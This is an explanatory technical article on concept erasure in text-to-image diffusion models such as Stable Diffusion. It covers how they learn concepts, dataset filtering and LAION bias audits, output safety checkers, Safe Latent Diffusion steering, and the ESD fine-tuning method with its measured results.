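# Concept erasure in diffusion models, and why more training data does not teach an image model to refuse

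## How an image model learns a concept, and why it has no built-in refusal

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. It starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each of many steps until an image remains. Most researchers in this field experiment on Stable Diffusion, released in 2022, because it is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its parameters (its weights) and change them. Such models train on huge collections of captioned pictures from the web and learn whatever those collections contain, including things the models' developers don't want them to draw, such as pornography, the faces of real people and the styles of living artists.

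Concept erasure is the attempt to fix this after training. In this literature, a concept is anything a user can ask for by name. Erasing one means changing a trained model so that it no longer draws that thing but still draws everything else as well as before. Because of how the network learns, this takes special methods, and training on more pictures does not achieve it.

### Learning to predict noise

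Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out the recipe that Stable Diffusion builds on. Training repeats one small exercise over and over. The program takes an image from the dataset, picks a step number at random between 1 and 1,000, and blends the image with random noise in proportions that depend on that number:

noisy image = √a × image + √(1 − a) × noise

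The quantity a falls from close to 1 at step 1, when the picture is nearly intact, to close to 0 by step 1,000, when almost none of it is left. At a = 0.64, the blend is 0.8 parts image to 0.6 parts noise. The network receives the blend and the step number and estimates the noise. The loss, the number that training is meant to reduce, is the squared difference between the true noise and the estimate. The monograph *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) calls the network a "noise detective". This training teaches the network about pictures because separating noise from a face requires some knowledge of what faces look like.

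To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise, has the network estimate the noise, subtracts a fraction of it, adds back a small random amount, and repeats. After the last repetition, it returns the resulting image, whatever it shows.

Doing this on full-size pictures is slow. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) first trained a separate network to compress each image into a much smaller grid of numbers, called a latent, and to expand it again. The noising and denoising then happen on the latent. A text encoder also turns the caption into lists of numbers, which the noise-predicting network takes as a further input. The loss is still the squared error of the noise estimate. This design became Stable Diffusion.

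The words enter through the cross-attention layers. At each of these layers, every location in the unfinished image has a query vector, and every word of the prompt has a key vector and a value vector. The layer scores the location's query against each word's key, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and gives the location the weighted average of the values. The formula is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where d is the dimension of the query and key vectors. *From Noise to Nuance* (2024) describes the effect as a soft matching of words to regions. With the prompt "a car under a tree", the word "car" should have the most weight where the car is forming.

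Concepts are also stored outside the cross-attention layers. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) compared two similar car images that Stable Diffusion made from different prompts. The cross-attention layers contributed to the car when the prompt contained the word "car". The self-attention layers, which relate parts of the image to one another, contributed car features with or without the word. Cutting a concept's link to its word may therefore leave the model able to draw it.

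The network learns whatever regularities the captions and pictures share, including ones nobody intended to teach it. Stable Diffusion trained on more than 2.32 billion English image-text pairs from LAION-5B, a public dataset of web images. In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022) looked up the 100 images in that data closest to the phrase "japanese body" and found explicit nudity in 90% of them, compared with an average of 22% across 50 countries. They then had Stable Diffusion generate 100 images for each country from the same kind of phrase, which did not mention nudity. More than 75% of the images for Japan were nudes, compared with an average of 35%.

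### Guidance

Stable Diffusion's users almost never sample from the bare noise estimate. They use guidance, a trick from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training the program blanks out the caption at random some of the time, so that one network learns to estimate noise both with and without a prompt. During generation the network makes both estimates at every step, and the program exaggerates the difference between them:

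guided estimate = estimate without prompt + s × (estimate with prompt − estimate without prompt)

Here s is the guidance scale, and 7.5 is a common setting. If the estimate for one coordinate of the latent is 0.2 without the prompt and 0.5 with it, the guided estimate is 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.3 = 2.45, far above both. A scale of 1 would give 0.5. (Ho and Salimans write the formula with w = s − 1, so this setting is w = 6.5 in their notation.) Guidance makes the images match the prompt more closely but reduces their variety, a trade-off that the textbook *Generative Models* (2026) also notes.

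The term in brackets is a direction toward whatever the prompt names, and stepping in the opposite direction moves the image away from it. Safe Latent Diffusion does this while generating an image, and from 2023 researchers used the same reversed step to produce training targets for erasure.

### Why the model cannot decline

Nothing in this process can refuse a request. The sampling loop runs for a set number of steps and then returns an image for any prompt, even an empty one. The loss compares two sets of noise values and has no term for whether an image is permitted. If the dataset contains pornography, learning to denoise it lowers the loss, as it does for any other subject. A larger dataset gives the network more to match and usually improves the match, but it doesn't add an output that means "no".

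A chatbot's output is text, and so is a refusal, so a developer can train it on examples in which the right reply is to decline. The nearest equivalent for an image model would be to train it on forbidden prompts paired with, say, a gray square. The model would still be drawing in response to those prompts, and the method would be only as reliable as the link it learned between those particular words and that picture. Many erasure methods do something similar, training the model to draw a harmless anchor concept when the prompt names the target concept, the one to be erased. Refusal therefore has to be defined more loosely for an image model than for a chatbot, as any arrangement that prevents a request for a barred image from producing it.

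When commercial image services refuse requests, the refusals come from software around the model. *VisualErase* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt in September 2026 to have a GPT-based service de-identify a photograph of Taylor Swift. The service rejected the first request when it checked the output. It rejected a reworded request at the input check, under its rule on public figures.

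### Four places to put a refusal

*AEGIS* (2026), a paper on concept erasure, sorts the options into four groups: filtering the training data, fine-tuning the weights, steering the generation, and screening the results.

Data filtering removes images of the concept from the dataset before training, as the makers of Stable Diffusion 2.0 did with explicit pictures. A developer who discovers a problem afterwards has to retrain from scratch. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a small set of examples, and most concept erasure is a form of fine-tuning.

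Safe Latent Diffusion is the standard example of steering. At each step, the network makes a third noise estimate, this one for a list of unwanted themes such as violence and nudity. The program then pushes the image away from those themes, but only in the coordinates where the prompt is pushing it toward them. This usually begins a few steps in, so that the composition stays roughly the same. Stronger settings change the image more; Schramowski and colleagues saw nudes gain a bikini at the medium setting and something closer to a dress at the strongest ones. On their own benchmark, the share of images that detectors flagged as inappropriate fell from 39% to 9% without retraining.

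Screening happens outside the model. Stable Diffusion came with a safety checker, an image classifier that withholds any finished picture that seems explicit. Other systems check the prompt as well.

Anyone who holds the weights can leave out steering and screening, because both are code that runs alongside the network. Gandikota and colleagues point out that Stable Diffusion's checker is easy to switch off, and Schramowski and colleagues found a public website generating images that the checker would have withheld, apparently without restriction. Only the effects of data filtering and weight changes are built into the downloaded model, which is the main practical argument for erasure. The protection is still limited, because a person who has the weights can also train them further. Gandikota and colleagues wrote in 2023 that their method "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access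 to model weights", but later tests did not support this claim.

Changes made at one of the four places can also interfere with changes made at another. Schramowski and colleagues advised against removing all inappropriate images from training data, arguing that a model can be steered away only from something it has learned to represent. The worry is reasonable, but their own experiment gives it little support, since filtered data and steering together worked better on Stable Diffusion 2.0 than either alone. One possible reason is that the filtering did not affect the text encoder, which had already been trained on other data.

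### Erasing a concept and unlearning data

Concept erasure is also called "concept unlearning", which invites confusion with the older problem of data unlearning. Data unlearning aims to produce a model that behaves as if particular training examples had never been used. The motive is usually legal, because a person has invoked a right to have their data deleted after a company has already trained on it.

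Researchers agree on what counts as success in data unlearning. The survey *Machine Unlearning* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard definition, which is that unlearning should produce the same model as training from scratch on the remaining data. Retraining usually takes too much computation, so researchers look for faster ways to approximate its result. In *Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, Alberti, Hasanaliyev and colleagues (2025) tried to remove six portraits, one at a time, from a model trained on 30,000 celebrity portraits. To test each removal, they added noise to the portrait, had the model restore it, and scored how closely the result resembled the original. Their method lowered the average score from 0.87 to 0.36 without harming the model's other images. A cruder method, which trains the network to do badly on the unwanted portrait, lowered the score to 0.02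 but ruined the model's other images.

There is no list of training images to remove for a concept. Gandikota and colleagues note that a model may have learned nudity or an artist's style from a large and unknown part of its data. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) uses Spiderman as an example. One could retrain without the copyrighted Spiderman images, but pictures of people in Halloween costumes would remain. Also removing comic books, spiders and the colors red and blue would take out a great deal that nobody meant to remove. Any choice of where to stop is somewhat arbitrary, and so is the "retrained" model it defines. The paper's real example is CommonCanvas, an image model trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licenses. Its dataset has no unlicensed copies of copyrighted Mickey Mouse images, but the model still draws a recognizable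 Mickey Mouse, because the dataset includes people's own photographs from places like Disney World.

*A Concept is More Than a Word* (2026) criticizes erasure methods that specify their target by a keyword, such as a celebrity's name, because web captions describe the same thing in many other ways. Erasing a concept also doesn't necessarily erase individual training images, so a model that no longer draws a painter's style on request may still hold a near-copy of a particular photograph. *Mitigating Sequential Reappearance in Diffusion Data-Point Unlearning* (2026) observes that concept-level methods don't remove an individual example precisely while sparing related content.

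In *Erasing Concepts from Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Few-shot Unlearning*, Fuchi and Takagi (2024) argue that concept erasure, too, should be judged against a retrained model. They could not train one because they lacked the computing power, and because the training data for CLIP, the OpenAI model that supplies Stable Diffusion's text encoder, are not public. Most researchers in the field have been in the same position and have judged erasure by the images a model produces when prompted.

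### How researchers score the results

The most common test for unsafe content is I2P ("inappropriate image prompts"), which Schramowski and colleagues released with Safe Latent Diffusion. It has 4,703 prompts that real users wrote for Stable Diffusion, in seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. Detectors flagged 39% of the images that Stable Diffusion 1.4 made from these prompts, but only 1.5% of the prompts have toxic wording, so a filter that blocks bad words would miss nearly all of the unsafe images.

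Researchers usually count nudity failures with NudeNet, a network that detects exposed body parts in an image. Papers differ in which parts they count and how confident the detector has to be, so their totals often aren't comparable. NudeNet also raises false alarms. In one recovery test on an erased model, Xiang and colleagues found that it flagged 36 of 118 cases, including male torsos, suits of armor and puppets, while a stricter check found no recognizable nudity in any of them. The two checks also gave different results for an unmodified model, Stable Diffusion 1.4, which scored 94.1% under NudeNet and 35.6% under the stricter check on ordinary nudity prompts. The stricter check's designers tuned it to avoid false alarms, and it missed 4 of 19 true cases in calibration. They were also using it to grade their own method. The true rate probably lies between the NudeNet score and the stricter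 one.

For styles, people and objects, researchers report classifier accuracy, the share of images in which a recognition network still identifies the target after erasure. Lower is better, but accuracy isn't always 100% before erasure. The style classifier that Xiang and colleagues used recognized Van Gogh's style in only 76% of the original model's attempts at it. Classifiers can also produce false positives. One meant to detect tench, a freshwater fish, often gave that label to fishing scenes with no tench in them.

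Two more measures check whether the model still works apart from the erased concept. The CLIP score uses CLIP to rate how well an image matches its prompt, and higher is better for the retained concepts, meaning everything the model should still draw. The score is a poor measure of the erasure itself. Fuchi and Takagi compared ways of erasing the Eiffel Tower, and the method with the lowest score on Eiffel Tower prompts, 0.111 against 0.256 for the original model, produced pictures unrelated to the prompt. Their own method also removed the landmark, but it drew a different tower and scored 0.212.

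FID, the Fréchet inception distance, compares the statistics of a large batch of generated images with those of real photographs, and a lower score is better. A typical run generates 30,000 images from the captions of COCO, a standard photo collection, and Stable Diffusion 1.4 scores about 14. FID doesn't measure the quality of individual images, and it can differ from human ratings. The strongest setting of Safe Latent Diffusion raised FID from 14.43 to 18.76, but about 64% of judgments in a user study rated the steered images as good as the originals or better.

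## 2022: larger web datasets and retraining on filtered data

When an image model draws something it shouldn't, an obvious suggestion is to give it more training data. That could mean scraping more of the web, filtering unwanted images out of what is scraped, or adding pictures of what the model should draw instead, and each would change the model differently.

Suppose that 0.1% of web images show some concept. A dataset of 400 million images then has 400,000 pictures of it, and a dataset of 2 billion has 2 million. The *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, from CompVis, the Munich research group that led version 1, lists 2,048 images per training step, so the concept would appear about twice per step with either dataset. But training on the larger one gives the network more varied examples and fewer repeats, which should help it draw the concept in new poses and settings. Scraping more of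 the web therefore tends to make the model better at drawing the concept its developers wanted to suppress.

An image model learns which pictures go with which captions, so adding good examples does not affect it the way it affects a chatbot. A billion extra photographs of clothed people would lower the concept's share of the dataset from 0.1% to about 0.07%, but all 2 million pictures of it would remain, along with their captions. A prompt that names the concept would still match those captions. Adding photographs might well change how the model responds to vague prompts. Stable Diffusion returned nudes for "japanese body" because the web pairs that phrase with them, and enough ordinary photographs with similar captions should change what the model returns by default.

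Filtering reduces the absolute number of harmful pictures, but it depends on a classifier to find them. If the classifier finds 90% of the 2 million, 200,000 remain, which is half as many as in the unfiltered dataset of 400 million. The classifier will also remove some harmless pictures by mistake.

### Auditing LAION at two sizes

The best evidence on the effect of dataset size comes from comparing LAION-400M, an early dataset of 400 million captioned images, with LAION-2B-en, the 2.32 billion English image-caption pairs used to train Stable Diffusion. Both come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In *On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) sampled 3.2 million captions from the smaller dataset and 12.8 million from the larger. They used Pysentimiento, an open-source language tool, to estimate the probability that each caption was hateful,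 aimed at a particular target, or aggressive. A caption failed if any of the three probabilities exceeded 0.5.

The failure rate was 0.298% for LAION-400M and 0.344% for LAION-2B-en, which is about 15% higher. The paper reports a more cautious rise of nearly 12%, because it compares the top of the smaller dataset's confidence interval with the bottom of the larger one's. Extrapolated to the full datasets, these rates give roughly 1.2 million failing captions in LAION-400M and 8 million in LAION-2B-en. Most of that growth is due to the larger dataset being nearly six times the size.

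The difference between the rates is statistically solid and held at every cut-off the researchers tried, but dataset size may not be the cause. LAION's curators used a CLIP model to discard images that matched their captions poorly, and they lowered the required similarity from 0.3 to 0.28 for the larger dataset. Birhane and colleagues suggest this change as a possible explanation, and they also suggest that the scraper may have moved on to worse parts of the web. The detector is also crude. A caption in their sample that jokingly pleaded for a man to burn his pants scored 0.517 for aggression, just enough to be flagged. The researchers scored only the text, so the result doesn't show how many images were hateful.

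The same researchers then tested models trained on each dataset. They used OpenCLIP models, which score how well a picture matches a caption, because OpenCLIP's developers had released the same designs trained on both. Each model matched 597 portraits from the Chicago Face Database, in which everyone wears the same gray T-shirt, to one of eight labels. One label was "human being", and the other seven were offensive, including "criminal" and "suspicious person". In the largest model, the share of Black men labeled "criminal" rose from 14% with the smaller dataset to 77% with the larger, and the share of Black women rose from 21% to 41%. The share of all faces labeled "human being" fell from 19% to 9%. The model's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard object-recognition test, rose from 73.9% to 75.4%, so a developer who checked only ImageNet accuracy would have thought the model had improved.

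A follow-up, *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024), tested 14 models and found that the extra data had the opposite effect in the smaller ones. The share of Black men labeled "criminal" fell from 99% to 80% in one and from 89% to 49% in another. The researchers acknowledge that other labels or another phrasing could reverse the results, and that training details they couldn't control probably mattered too. The test also forces a choice among eight labels, seven of them insulting, so the percentages don't indicate how often such a model would call someone a criminal in ordinary use. Other audits are consistent with the large-model result, however. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) reviews that literature and cites an audit in which moving to the larger dataset doubled the gender skew of OpenCLIP models.

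These are also not image generators, but Stable Diffusion reads prompts through a text encoder from a CLIP-type model. In *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024) found that Stable Diffusion models with such an encoder pick up biased impressions of faces. The audits are evidence against a hope that was common among dataset builders, that bad material would average out as a dataset grew, though they don't prove that more web data always makes a model worse.

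### Retraining Stable Diffusion on filtered data

LAION's creators had responded to earlier criticism by labeling potentially inappropriate images in LAION-5B. They left those images in so that users could decide whether to use them. Schramowski and colleagues report that the developers of Stable Diffusion chose to keep them for version 1. For version 2.0, released in November 2022, Stability AI removed explicit images and trained a new model from scratch, according to its *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card*.

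Stability AI filtered the images with LAION's own classifier, which scores each picture from 0 (safe) to 1 (unsafe). LAION recommended a cut-off of 0.5 and measured 96% accuracy on 3,000 hand-labeled pictures. Stability AI set the cut-off at 0.1, which excluded even images with low unsafe scores. The classifier doesn't check captions, so filtering with it removes only some of the abusive text. In *Into the LAION's Den* (2023), Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues found that at LAION's recommended setting, about 6% of the captions on rejected images were probably hateful, compared with 0.24% on the images that passed.

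Retraining took a lot of computing time. Gandikota and colleagues put it at 150,000 GPU-hours, but that figure comes from the model card they cite, which is for version 1. Stability AI's card for 2.0 gives 200,000 hours on Nvidia A100 chips, under a heading that still refers to version 1. On the 256 chips it lists, that would take about a month. Few developers could do this every time they found another concept to remove.

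Gandikota and colleagues measured the effect of the filtering by generating an image for each of the 4,703 I2P prompts and running the results through NudeNet. Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced 796 images with exposed body parts, about 17%, and version 2.0 produced 417, about 9%. Their own fine-tuning method reduced the count to 134. A very strict filter and a full retraining had therefore reduced detected nudity by a little under half. Some of the remaining detections may be false alarms, since the researchers found NudeNet unreliable, especially on male genitalia. When they checked that category by hand, version 2.0 had 60% fewer cases than version 1.4. Artnet News had reported that the new filter removed the ability to make explicit images, which was clearly an overstatement.

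The reduction cannot be attributed to the filter alone, either, because Stability AI changed other things at the same time. Its *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release* presents a new text encoder, LAION's OpenCLIP, as a main feature of the model, where version 1 had used OpenAI's CLIP. The training schedule and the selection of images for visual appeal also changed. The encoder matters especially for this comparison because people wrote the I2P prompts for the original Stable Diffusion. Some of those prompts may have produced less nudity in 2.0 simply because the new encoder encoded them differently.

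Something like that seems to have happened with artists' styles. Users of version 1 had learned to add the name of the fantasy illustrator Greg Rutkowski to their prompts to get better-looking pictures, but this stopped working in 2.0. Willison (2022), in *Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the Importance of Negative Prompts for Good Results*, attributed the change to the encoder. If he was right, a style can seem to disappear from a model even when nobody has removed the pictures from its training data. Isolating the effect of filtering requires training two otherwise identical models, one with the concept in its data and one without, which researchers later did on a smaller scale.

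### What users got, and version 2.1

Meyer (2022), in the Fortune newsletter *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology is like a sprint*, called version 2.0's images noticeably better but the company's choices controversial. Many users were unhappy, as the title of The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected—Or Wanted* suggests. That newsletter, too, described the encoder as the most important change.

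Stability AI itself put more weight on the filter. In *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), it wrote that the new dataset had improved architecture, interiors, wildlife and landscapes, but that the filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset". Users had to work harder to get good pictures of people. With a cut-off of 0.1, the filter excluded even photographs that only slightly resembled pornography, presumably including many pictures of swimwear, sports and dance.

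So Stability AI loosened the filter in version 2.1, which came out within weeks. The cut-off rose from 0.1 to 0.98, according to Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v2-1-base Model Card*, so the filter dropped an image only if the classifier was almost certain it was explicit. The company trained the existing 2.0 model on this wider selection for another 220,000 steps, about a sixth of the 1.4 million that the base model had already had. Stability AI said this improved anatomy and hands and widened the range of styles while still keeping adult content out.

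The two cut-offs are close to opposite ends of the scale, and neither gave the company what it wanted. The classifier gives each picture a single score, so a stricter cut-off removes more nudity but also more of the other photographs of people. A better classifier would make fewer errors, but some loss is likely even with a good one, because the pictures that teach a model about bodies, skin and poses overlap with the ones a developer wants to exclude.

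GLIDE, a text-to-image model that OpenAI described in 2021, is the extreme case of filtering. Gandikota and colleagues cite it as an example of removing all people from the training images, which avoids having to separate acceptable pictures of people from unacceptable ones. The remaining images include no nudes or politicians for the model to imitate, but also no nurses, weddings or football crowds. OpenAI could accept that loss in a model for researchers, but a company selling a general-purpose image generator could not. Stability AI had changed course after losing only some of its pictures of people.

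### The output filter

Developers had cheaper options that did not change the training, such as the safety checker bundled with Stable Diffusion. According to a copy of the model card hosted by DeepInfra, a company that runs models for customers, the checker converts the image into a CLIP embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and compares this with a fixed list of barred concepts. Each concept has its own hand-set similarity threshold, and the software withholds the image if it exceeds any of these thresholds.

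The developers kept the list of concepts hidden to make the checker harder to reverse-engineer, but users who ran the model themselves could switch the checker off. Gandikota and colleagues cite a tutorial from August 2022, the month Stable Diffusion was released, with a title about removing the filter in five seconds. The checker is much more useful on a company's own servers, where users can't change the code.

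### Steering with Safe Latent Diffusion

Safe Latent Diffusion intervenes earlier, while the image is forming, using an extra noise estimate for a list of unwanted themes. Schramowski and colleagues modeled the default list on the content policies of services such as OpenAI's DALL-E. It has 20 terms, including "hate", "harassment", "weapons" and "cruelty", and anyone can add or delete terms without retraining the model.

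The program subtracts a correction inside the ordinary guidance formula:

steered estimate = estimate without prompt + s × (estimate with prompt − estimate without prompt − correction)

correction = w × (estimate for unwanted themes − estimate without prompt)

The program calculates the weight w separately for each coordinate of the latent. It subtracts the estimate for the unwanted themes from the estimate with the prompt. If the difference is above a small threshold, which the researchers suggest setting between 0 and 0.03, w is 0 and the program leaves that coordinate unchanged. Otherwise, w grows with the size of the difference, up to a maximum of 1. The program multiplies the difference by a large number, at least 100 in the recommended settings, so even a small difference can bring w to 1.

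Suppose the estimate for one coordinate is 0.2 without the prompt and 0.5 with it. At a guidance scale of 7.5, ordinary guidance gives 2.45. If the estimate for the unwanted themes is 0.6, subtracting it from 0.5 gives −0.1, which is below the threshold. With w at its maximum, the correction is 0.4, and the steered estimate is 0.2 + 7.5 × (0.3 − 0.4) = −0.55, which reverses the direction of the step. If the estimate for the unwanted themes were 0.3 instead, the difference would be 0.2, well above the threshold, and the program would leave the value at 2.45.

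A momentum term strengthens corrections that keep the same direction from step to step. Schramowski and colleagues combined the momentum term with the threshold, the multiplier and the delayed start into four presets of increasing strength, reasoning that an artist and a four-year-old need different presets.

Flagged images on I2P fell from 39% to 9%, a proportionally larger drop than between Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the first covers all seven I2P categories and the second only nudity. Still, steering took far less computation than retraining, adding only one pass through the network at each step.

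How much the method reduces image quality is less certain. When Gandikota and colleagues repeated the FID test, they got worse scores than its designers had, 18.71 instead of 16.90 at the medium setting and 25.29 instead of 18.76 at the strongest. Each group was promoting its own method. The CLIP score hardly changed at any setting, so the images still matched their prompts.

Steering also works on narrower targets. Gandikota and colleagues replaced the list of themes with the name of a living artist and asked 13 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how confident they were that a picture was by that artist. Genuine works averaged 3.85 and Stable Diffusion's imitations 3.21, slightly above real works by similar artists. Safe Latent Diffusion lowered the imitations' average to 2.00. Entering the artist's name as a negative prompt, a simpler method that users had already discovered, did nearly as well,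 at 2.22. A negative prompt describes what the image should not contain, and guidance pushes the image away from that description.

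## 2023: fine-tuning a model to stop drawing a named concept

Negative prompts and Safe Latent Diffusion steer each image away from a concept while the model generates it. In March 2023, Gandikota and colleagues published Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which builds this steering into the model by fine-tuning its weights. ESD became a standard point of comparison for later methods.

### From a goal to a training target

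ESD starts from a description of how often the edited model should produce each possible image:

new probability of an image ∝ old probability of the image / (probability that the image shows the concept)^η

Here ∝ means "is proportional to", η (eta) is the strength of the erasure, and both probabilities on the right come from the original model. Suppose that model is equally likely to draw two images, one with a 90% probability of showing the concept and the other with a 1% probability. The formula makes the second image 90 times as likely as the first at strength 1, and 90³, or 729,000, times as likely at strength 3. The concept becomes rare, but its probability never reaches zero.

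Stable Diffusion has no classifier that gives the probability that an image shows a concept. Bayes' rule rewrites that probability in terms the model can handle:

P(concept | image) = P(image | concept) × P(concept) / P(image)

Here P(image | concept) describes the images the model draws when the prompt names the concept, and P(image) describes those it draws without a prompt. Putting this into the goal and taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction. The next step is to take the gradient, which is the direction in which a small change to the image raises its log-probability fastest. P(concept) is the same for every image, so it drops out:

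new direction = direction without prompt − η × (direction with concept − direction without prompt)

Removing noise makes an image more probable, and at any given noise level the model's noise estimate is just this direction multiplied by a negative constant. The constant is the same in every term, so the formula also holds for the noise estimates:

target = estimate without prompt − η × (estimate with concept − estimate without prompt)

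This is the guidance formula with the plus sign changed to a minus. In the earlier example, the estimate for one coordinate was 0.2 without the prompt and 0.5 with it. At strength 1, the new target for the estimate with the prompt is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. When someone later generates an image with guidance at 7.5, the program calculates 0.2 + 7.5 × (−0.3) = −2.05, where the original model gave 2.45, so the prompt now pushes the image away from the concept it names.

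The goal in the derivation covers every image the model might produce, but the training target applies only to the estimate the model makes when the prompt names the concept. The method doesn't directly train the model's response to a prompt that leads to the same picture without naming the concept.

### The training loop

Training uses two copies of Stable Diffusion. One stays frozen, and the other is trained into the erased model. In each round, the changing copy starts from random noise and partly generates an image of the concept. The frozen copy then estimates the noise in this unfinished image twice, once with the concept's name as the prompt and once without a prompt, and the program combines the two estimates into the target. It then adjusts the changing copy so that its estimate for the concept's name moves closer to that target. The loss is again a squared difference. Gandikota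 and colleagues ran 1,000 rounds per concept, with one image per round.

The developer supplies only the concept's name. The model generates its own training images, so nobody has to collect pornography or an artist's paintings to stop it from producing such images. As fine-tuning erases the concept, the training images show less and less of it.

The calculation that gave −2.05 assumes that the estimate without a prompt stays at 0.2. ESD's loss does not keep it there, and both estimates come from the same weights, so changing one can shift the other. In *All but One*, Hong, Lee and Woo (2023) argued that this drift can harm images unrelated to the concept. Their method penalizes any change in the estimate without a prompt.

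### Which layers to tune

Gandikota and colleagues tested two main versions of ESD. ESD-x tunes only the cross-attention layers, while ESD-u tunes the other layers instead. Those other layers can help draw a car even when the prompt doesn't include the word "car".

ESD-x is the better choice for erasing an artist's style. A user who wants a Van Gogh imitation normally types his name, so changing how the model responds to the name is enough. When the researchers erased Van Gogh with ESD-u, parts of his style also disappeared from images in the styles of other painters. Those painters share brushwork and color with him, and ESD-u had changed layers that affect the output for every prompt.

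Nudity is a different problem because it often appears unprompted. Few I2P prompts mention it, so weakening the model's response to the word "nudity" should help less than changing the layers that draw bodies. In I2P's sexual category, detectors flagged 35% of the original model's images. At strength 3, that fell to 23% with ESD-x and 12% with ESD-u.

A later test gave the opposite result. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Safe Self-Distillation of Internet-Scale Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, generated 5,000 images from prompts that combined a country's name with the word "body". NudeNet flagged 74% of the original model's images, 43% of those from ESD-u and 14% of those from ESD-x. The prompts may explain the difference. They all contained "body", a word close in meaning to "nudity", so a change in how the model responds to words could affect them all, while I2P's prompts are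 much more varied. If so, the better version depends on how users come across the concept, which a developer can't always know in advance.

### What ESD removed, and what else it changed

After only a short run of fine-tuning, ESD-u at strength 1 produced 134 images with exposed body parts on the full set of I2P prompts, about a third as many as Stable Diffusion 2.0. Its FID on ordinary photo captions was 13.68, slightly better than the original model's 14.50. Gandikota and colleagues suggest the score improved because the reference photographs contain no nudity, so a model that draws less of it matches them more closely.

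However, FID did not capture all of the damage. The researchers also had the nudity-erased models draw ten kinds of everyday object and checked how often a classifier still recognized the objects. The table shows those results beside the example coordinate.

| Strength (η) | Training target in the example | After guidance at 7.5 | Reduction in nudity | Loss of accuracy on objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
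| 1 | −0.1 | −2.05 | 83% | 7% |
| 3 | −0.7 | −6.55 | 88% | 14% |
| 10 | −2.8 | −22.3 | 92% | 34% |

Most of the reduction in nudity came at the lowest strength, 1. Raising the strength to 10 removed about half of the nudity that remained but made the damage to unrelated objects almost five times as large.

Erasing whole classes of object was harder. The researchers trained ten ESD-u models, each with one class erased, and generated 500 images of every class from each model. On average, the classifier recognized the erased class in 78.2% of images before erasure and 12.6% afterwards. Accuracy on the other nine classes fell from 78.2% to 63.2%. In the model with the French horn erased, accuracy on French horns fell from 99.6% to 0.4%, but accuracy on the other classes also fell, from 75.8% to 49.4%.

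Erasing "church" had the opposite result. The classifier still recognized a church in 54.2% of images, down from 73.8%, and the other classes lost only about seven points. The model stopped drawing crosses but still drew the buildings. Parachutes similarly lost their ribs but remained recognizable in 23.8% of images. Because ESD pushes against the difference between the estimates with and without the name, it may act most strongly on a concept's most distinctive details and leave the rest of the object in place.

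These numbers depend heavily on who ran the test. In *SalUn*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023) applied ESD to the same ten classes and found that 99.4% of images no longer showed the erased class. The figure for churches was 98.6%. Both groups used the same type of classifier, so they probably ran ESD with different settings. An accuracy figure for ESD is of little use without a measure of the damage to other classes.

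The results for artists' styles were stronger. In the study with 13 raters, images from ESD-x averaged 1.12 on the five-point scale, close to the minimum of 1 and well below the averages for Safe Latent Diffusion and negative prompts. ESD-x also disturbed other styles less. Imitations of artists whom the researchers had not erased averaged 2.92 with ESD-x, 2.50 with Safe Latent Diffusion and 2.44 with negative prompts, compared with 3.21 with the unedited model.

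The study covered only five artists or series, and ESD's score of 1.12 is a mixed result. Real works by similar artists averaged 3.16, so a model could stop copying a painter and still score far higher than 1.12. ESD had pushed its images well away from anything the painter might have made, as expected from its target.

Erasing one wording of a concept also partly erased others, so the method was evidently responding to more than the exact words. The researchers ran ESD-x on five descriptions of the Eiffel Tower, such as "Famous Tower in Paris", and then asked for the tower by name. It appeared in an average of 38 images out of 100, compared with 79 before.

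### Training in reverse

ESD's training target specifies what the model should move away from but not what it should draw instead. Gradient ascent, a simpler method, has a worse form of this weakness. It adjusts the weights to increase the model's error on pictures of the concept, whereas ordinary training reduces that error.

In *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023) first tried gradient ascent, which rewards the model for wrong noise estimates on images of the concept. They stopped the reward once the error reached a set level and penalized large changes to the weights, but longer training still produced increasingly noisy images and damaged related concepts. Erasing R2D2, the Star Wars robot, also damaged the model's images of BB8, another robot from the series. A given noisy picture has one correct noise estimate and endless wrong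 ones, and gradient ascent does not steer the model toward a wrong estimate that leads to a sensible image.

Heng and Soh (2023), in *Selective Amnesia*, also identified a mathematical problem with training a model in reverse to forget a concept. A diffusion model's training loss gives only a lower bound on an image's log-probability, a value that the log-probability cannot fall below. Ordinary training works because raising this bound forces the probability up, but reverse training lowers the bound, which can leave the probability where it was. They demonstrated this on a small image generator of another type, trained on handwritten digits. After they trained it in reverse to forget the digit 0, it still drew zeros, and it drew the other digits worse than before.

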